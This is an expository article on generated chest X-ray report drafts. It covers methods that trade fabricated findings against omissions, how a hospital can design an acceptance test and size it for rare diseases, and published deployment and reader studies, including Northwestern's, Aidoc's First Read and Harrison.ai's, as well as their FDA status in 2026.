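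Several generators can also check one another, with the trade that Wang and Li found in HalluCXR: fewer fabrications but more omissions.

### What each method needs

Reward training takes the most computing time before use and adds none afterwards. Musinguzi and colleagues trained with rewards for 35 hours on eight graphics processors to cover 74,000 examples, compared with 3 hours for two passes through 120,000 examples in ordinary training. EditGRPO needed an estimated five days on four processors to cover about a quarter of its MIMIC-CXR training data. A hospital that cannot retrain its generator can only use methods that act on word probabilities or on finished drafts. If it has no access to the probabilities, it can only use methods that act on finished drafts.

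| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work for each report | Likely trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for disease F1 | Retraining with many drafts per film, and a labeler | None | Fewer missed findings, mostly common ones, for some new fabrications |
| Extra reward for rare findings | The same, plus a weight for each finding | None | Fewer missed rare findings for more fabricated ones |
| CCD | A classifier and access to word probabilities | About 45% more time | Unknown, since the tests give only F1 for diseases |
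| LEAD | Retraining with disease labels | Extra calculation in every layer | Unknown for the same reason |
| Retrieved phrases | A collection of past reports and an aligned encoder | A search and a language-model call | Less free invention for details borrowed from other patients |
| Audit that deletes disputed findings | A classifier and a labeler | One classifier run | Fewer fabricated findings for more missed ones |
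| Audit that alerts a radiologist | The same | A second look at each warning | Fewer errors of both kinds for more of the radiologist's time |
| Sentence-by-sentence fact checking | Films with true and altered statements | One check per sentence | Fewer false statements, with omissions left as they were |
| Combining several generators | Several working generators | One draft from each | Fewer fabricated findings for more omissions |

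## Testing a generator before radiologists use its drafts

A hospital cannot rely on published scores, because a generator may do much worse on the hospital's own films, as Fan and colleagues found with their small local collection. The hospital also has to find out what happens when radiologists edit the drafts, since the patient's doctor receives the edited report.

### An acceptance test, in order

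1. Run the generator on consecutive films from the hospital and keep the drafts hidden from everyone who treats patients.
2. Collect a second set of films from the archive, enriched with the rare findings that matter most to the hospital.
3. Mix the drafts with reports by the hospital's radiologists, and have other radiologists check them all against the films without knowing which are generated.
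4. Count the fabricated findings per 100 films in the consecutive set and the miss rate for each disease in the enriched set.
5. Score the normal films separately.
6. Run the same films through the generator with its label constraint switched off.

The hospital should set its pass marks before testing the generator, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find an average that makes them look acceptable.

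*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden run at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. The system generated pneumothorax alerts in real time for 11 weeks, but no clinician received them. Hiding a generator's drafts also protects the reference reports, because a radiologist who edits a draft may keep its wording and its mistakes. According to the paper's supplement, Northwestern's generator had a macro F1 of 0.426 when scored against 5,000 chest reports that radiologists had written without drafts.

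The human reports in step 3 show how many errors the checkers would find even without a generator. Radiologists rejected 31% of the original reports in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, so a 35% rejection rate for drafts would mean little by itself. Using the same normal report for every case is another useful comparison and takes almost no work to add.

At Northwestern, reviewers interpreted each film themselves before they graded the report, and nobody graded their own work. Reviewers also need a rule for settling disagreements. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) used two radiologists to annotate each example, and a third if they disagreed. If all three differed, a chest specialist read their reasons and decided. Having radiologists grade separately is safer than having one grade a report and others review the grade, because the first opinion can sway the rest.

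Normal films need a separate score because the overall score depends on the mix of patients. If a generator fabricates 10 findings per 100 normal films and 50 per 100 abnormal ones, its overall rate would be 30 per 100 in a department where half the films are normal and 18 per 100 where 80% are. A third department could estimate its own rate from the two separate rates and its share of normal films, but not from either overall rate alone.

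Every fabricated finding also takes up a radiologist's time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down each detection and decide whether it is real.

### How many films the test needs

The overall rate of fabrication is easy to measure. If 1,000 consecutive drafts contain 200 fabricated findings, the true rate is probably between 17 and 23 per 100 drafts.

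Miss rates for rare diseases are much more expensive. To estimate a sensitivity $s$ (recall for a single disease) to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many films that show the disease:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 points, $n$ is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 positive films. If 0.5% of patients have the disease, collecting that many requires about 12,400 consecutive films.

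| Share of films with the disease | Consecutive films for a margin of 10 points | For a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,240 | 4,920 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 0.5% | 12,400 | 49,200 |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 246,000 |

These figures are averages, so a run of 12,400 films would include fewer than 62 positive ones about half the time. A hospital would need about 15,300 films to be 95% sure of reaching 62. If the generator's sensitivity were only 30%, which is closer to what many generators achieve on rare findings, the hospital would need 81 positive films instead of 62.

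Small test sets give very rough estimates of a generator's accuracy. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists evaluated drafts for 135 films chosen to cover 14 categories of finding, or about 10 films per category. They judged 60.7% of the drafts completely correct and 89.6% correct apart from minor omissions. If a generator finds 8 of 10 cases in a category, its true sensitivity for that category could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

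An automatic judge can do the first pass on 12,400 drafts, which are too many to check by hand. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch, the judge that compares reports finding by finding, they confirmed 99.4% of its "no error" decisions, according to Corbière and colleagues. Its count of significant errors was within one of the radiologists' corrected count in 88% of the studies. Radiologists could therefore concentrate on the findings that the judge marks as errors. They would also have to check a random sample of the rest against the films, because the judge compares only text and cannot detect a fracture that both reports leave out.

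### What an enriched set can and cannot measure

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so a hospital can measure it on 62 positive films from the archive instead of waiting for 12,400 new films. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many healthy patients are in the set, and a set enriched with positive films has far too few to estimate that share.

Suppose a generator reports a rare finding in 80% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. In an enriched set of 62 positive and 300 negative films, it would report about 50 true cases and 3 false ones, so 6% of its positive reports would be false. In 12,400 consecutive films at 0.5% prevalence, it would report the same 50 true cases and about 123 false ones, so 71% of its positive reports would be false.

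A hospital could try to correct for this by combining the false-alarm rate from the enriched set with its own prevalence, but the estimate would be imprecise. Three false alarms in 300 films are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the share of alarms that are false could be anywhere from a third to almost nine in ten.

Combining the two sets gives a better estimate. With 3,000 consecutive films, the hospital would expect about 30 false alarms. If the sensitivity is 80%, that narrows the estimated share of reported findings that are false to roughly 60% to 77%. So 62 archived positives and 3,000 consecutive films can be nearly as informative as 12,400 consecutive films.

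Enriched sets also tend to make the generator's sensitivity look better than it is. Hospital staff usually find the positive films by searching old reports, so the set leaves out subtle cases that radiologists overlooked. Adding cases that came to light later, through a CT scan or a correction to the report, would help somewhat.

### Switching off the label constraint

How a hospital can test a generator without its label constraint depends on the design. If the constraint audits the finished draft or adjusts word probabilities during writing, the hospital can skip that step. A diagnosis prompt is harder to remove. A decoder that learned to write from labels will do badly without them, so blanking the prompt would make the constraint look more useful than it is. The fair comparison is with a copy of the generator trained without labels. Auxiliary classification, alignment and rewards need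 the same comparison, because they have already changed the network by the time the hospital receives it. Usually only the maker can supply that copy, and the hospital would have to ask for it before buying.

Both versions should be tested on the same films. Suppose that of 62 films with a pneumothorax, both versions report it in 36, only the version with labels reports it in 14, only the version without labels reports it in 4, and neither does in 8. Only the 18 films on which they differ help show whether the labels make a difference. If they made none, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the labels probably help.

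The consecutive films show how many false findings the constraint adds. In this example, the constraint raises sensitivity by 16 points, which at 0.5% prevalence means 8 more pneumothoraxes found in 10,000 films. If it also raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, the drafts would contain about 50 more false reports of pneumothorax.

### What happened at Northwestern

The Northwestern study is the most detailed account of generated drafts in routine care. Its generator is small by current standards and was trained on 4.2 million of the hospital system's own imaging studies. It drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body from the current film, one earlier film and the reason for the examination. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 studies, 82% of them chest X-rays. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared these with 11,980 studies that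 the same radiologists had reported before they had the drafts.

Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds with drafts, although 7 of the 22 radiologists became slower. Radiologists typically changed about 30% of the words in a chest draft. They later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. Corrections are a weak measure of error because a report is corrected only if somebody notices the mistake.

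The better evidence comes from a blinded review of 800 reports, half for chest films and half for other body parts. Radiologists had used drafts for half of each group. Reports written with and without drafts did not differ significantly in clinical accuracy, or in how often they omitted or added something. But the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of reports, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

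The accuracy of the pneumothorax alerts was closer to a measure of the drafts' quality. The program searched 97,651 drafts for a new pneumothorax that might need treatment, and excluded patients with recent surgery, a chest tube or a known pneumothorax. It raised 78 alerts, of which 56 were correct. According to the radiologists' reports, 33 films showed a pneumothorax that met the criteria and led to a call to the patient's doctors. The program flagged 24 of these (73%).

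The almost 100,000 films included only 33 cases, so the estimated detection rate has a wide margin, roughly 55% to 85%. Collecting 62 cases at the same prevalence would take more than 180,000 films. The errors are consistent with a decoder that reports rare findings as absent unless the evidence is strong. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

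Some alerts could have helped patients. One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

Northwestern tested its own product. Eight of the paper's 14 authors declared patents or patent applications, and Northwestern's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes the tool as being in the early stages of commercialization. The paper also states that the comparison was not randomized.

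### First Read and the reader studies

Aidoc, which sells AI for hospitals, announced much better results for its drafting product, First Read, on November 30, 2026. The announcement, in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), covers more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists rated the finished reports without knowing which a colleague had written with First Read.

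| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |

This is consistent with the Northwestern result. With 200 chest reports in each of Northwestern's groups, the same improvement would have meant about 10 faulty reports without drafts and 7 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,700 reports per group.

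With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation for Aidoc's figures, but bias is a real possibility. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the evidence comes from the company itself. The way cases ended up in each group could have skewed the results. For instance, if radiologists chose when to use a draft, they may have used it for easier films.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* had two junior radiologists report each patient's images, one starting from a generated draft and the other working alone. A senior radiologist then finalized the report. The average quality score was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. That is a good result for junior readers, but an average score does not show which findings they missed or invented.

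Other reader studies mostly measured speed. In one, described in Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, taking 19.8 seconds per film with drafts and 34.2 without. They were also more sensitive to some findings with drafts.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a label constraint. Northwestern's generator had no such constraint, because it was trained only to predict the words of reports. The First Read study compares radiologists who had the whole product with radiologists who did not. A study of abdominal and pelvic CT by Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) comes closest, with a system that detects 63 findings and turns them into draft text. Seven radiologists read 50 cases each, but the study evaluates the assistance as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the drafting.

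The studies also don't report rare diseases separately, except for Northwestern's pneumothorax alerts. The Northwestern team compared accuracy by CheXpert category but had to leave out consolidation because it had too few cases, and consolidation is far from the rarest of the 14 categories. A disease present in 0.5% of patients would have appeared in about one of the 200 chest reports written with drafts.

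### Whether radiologists catch the errors

A draft can make a radiologist worse at finding a disease. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10% of pneumothoraxes, the drafts miss 30%, and the radiologist never deletes a correct finding. The final reports then miss 30% times the share of the drafts' misses that the radiologist leaves uncorrected, so the radiologist has to correct more than two-thirds of the drafts' misses to do better than working alone.

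If the drafts miss a rare finding 70% of the time, the radiologist has to correct more than 86% of those misses, which are also likely to be on the harder films. So drafts may be most dangerous for rare diseases, depending on how much a false "no pneumothorax" reduces the radiologist's vigilance.

Researchers can plant errors in drafts to test whether radiologists catch them. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) is a pilot study that used this method. One radiologist and two residents read 20 chest CT scans, alternating between their normal method and editing a simulated draft. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports and put one to three deliberate errors into half of the cases.

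Each reader edited about 10 drafts, so the three together saw a flawed one only about 15 times. If they had corrected 12 of the 15, the true correction rate could still be anywhere from 52% to 96%. Splitting the errors into fabricated findings, false denials and silent omissions would leave about five of each. Because they were taking part in a study, the readers may also have been more alert than they would be at the end of a long shift.

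A hospital could add a larger version to its acceptance test. The hospital would plant each kind of error in separate drafts, include rare findings, and have the same radiologists read comparable films without drafts. The drafts would have to stay out of patient care. Most should be correct, because radiologists who expect an error in every second draft will check more carefully than usual.

Two sources suggest why it is worth testing how carefully radiologists check drafts. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, argues that drafts in a radiologist's own style should make discrepancies easier to spot, but familiar prose could just as well be easier to approve without a second look. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a study in which five radiologists accepted drafts more readily as the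 trial went on. They may have learned that the drafts were good or started to check less.

As a safeguard, Northwestern lets only approved attending radiologists open the drafts and requires them to attest that they have interpreted the images independently. These attestations are easy to audit, but they don't show how closely a radiologist looked at the images.

### The regulatory position at the end of 2026

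The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted Breakthrough Device Designation to drafting products from Aidoc and Harrison.ai. The designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency and priority review, but it does not permit the maker to sell the product or mean that the FDA has found it safe or effective.

On June 25, Aidoc (2026) announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for software that analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. According to a footnote in Imaging Technology News' version of the announcement, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the designation covers only four life-threatening findings and the product is for investigational use only. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc also plans a feature that would draft reports covering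 more than 100 findings. Aidoc was still calling First Read investigational at the end of November.

Harrison.ai announced its FDA Breakthrough Device Designation in late November. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company states that the device is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. The company also reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study.

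Its internal validation comes closer to measuring missed findings. Across 14 findings that the American College of Radiology classes as actionable, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. That is encouraging, but a hospital also needs to know how many findings the drafts invented and how many they missed that the radiologist would have caught.

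Harrison.ai notes that only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorization. It has won clearance for two of its four designated devices.
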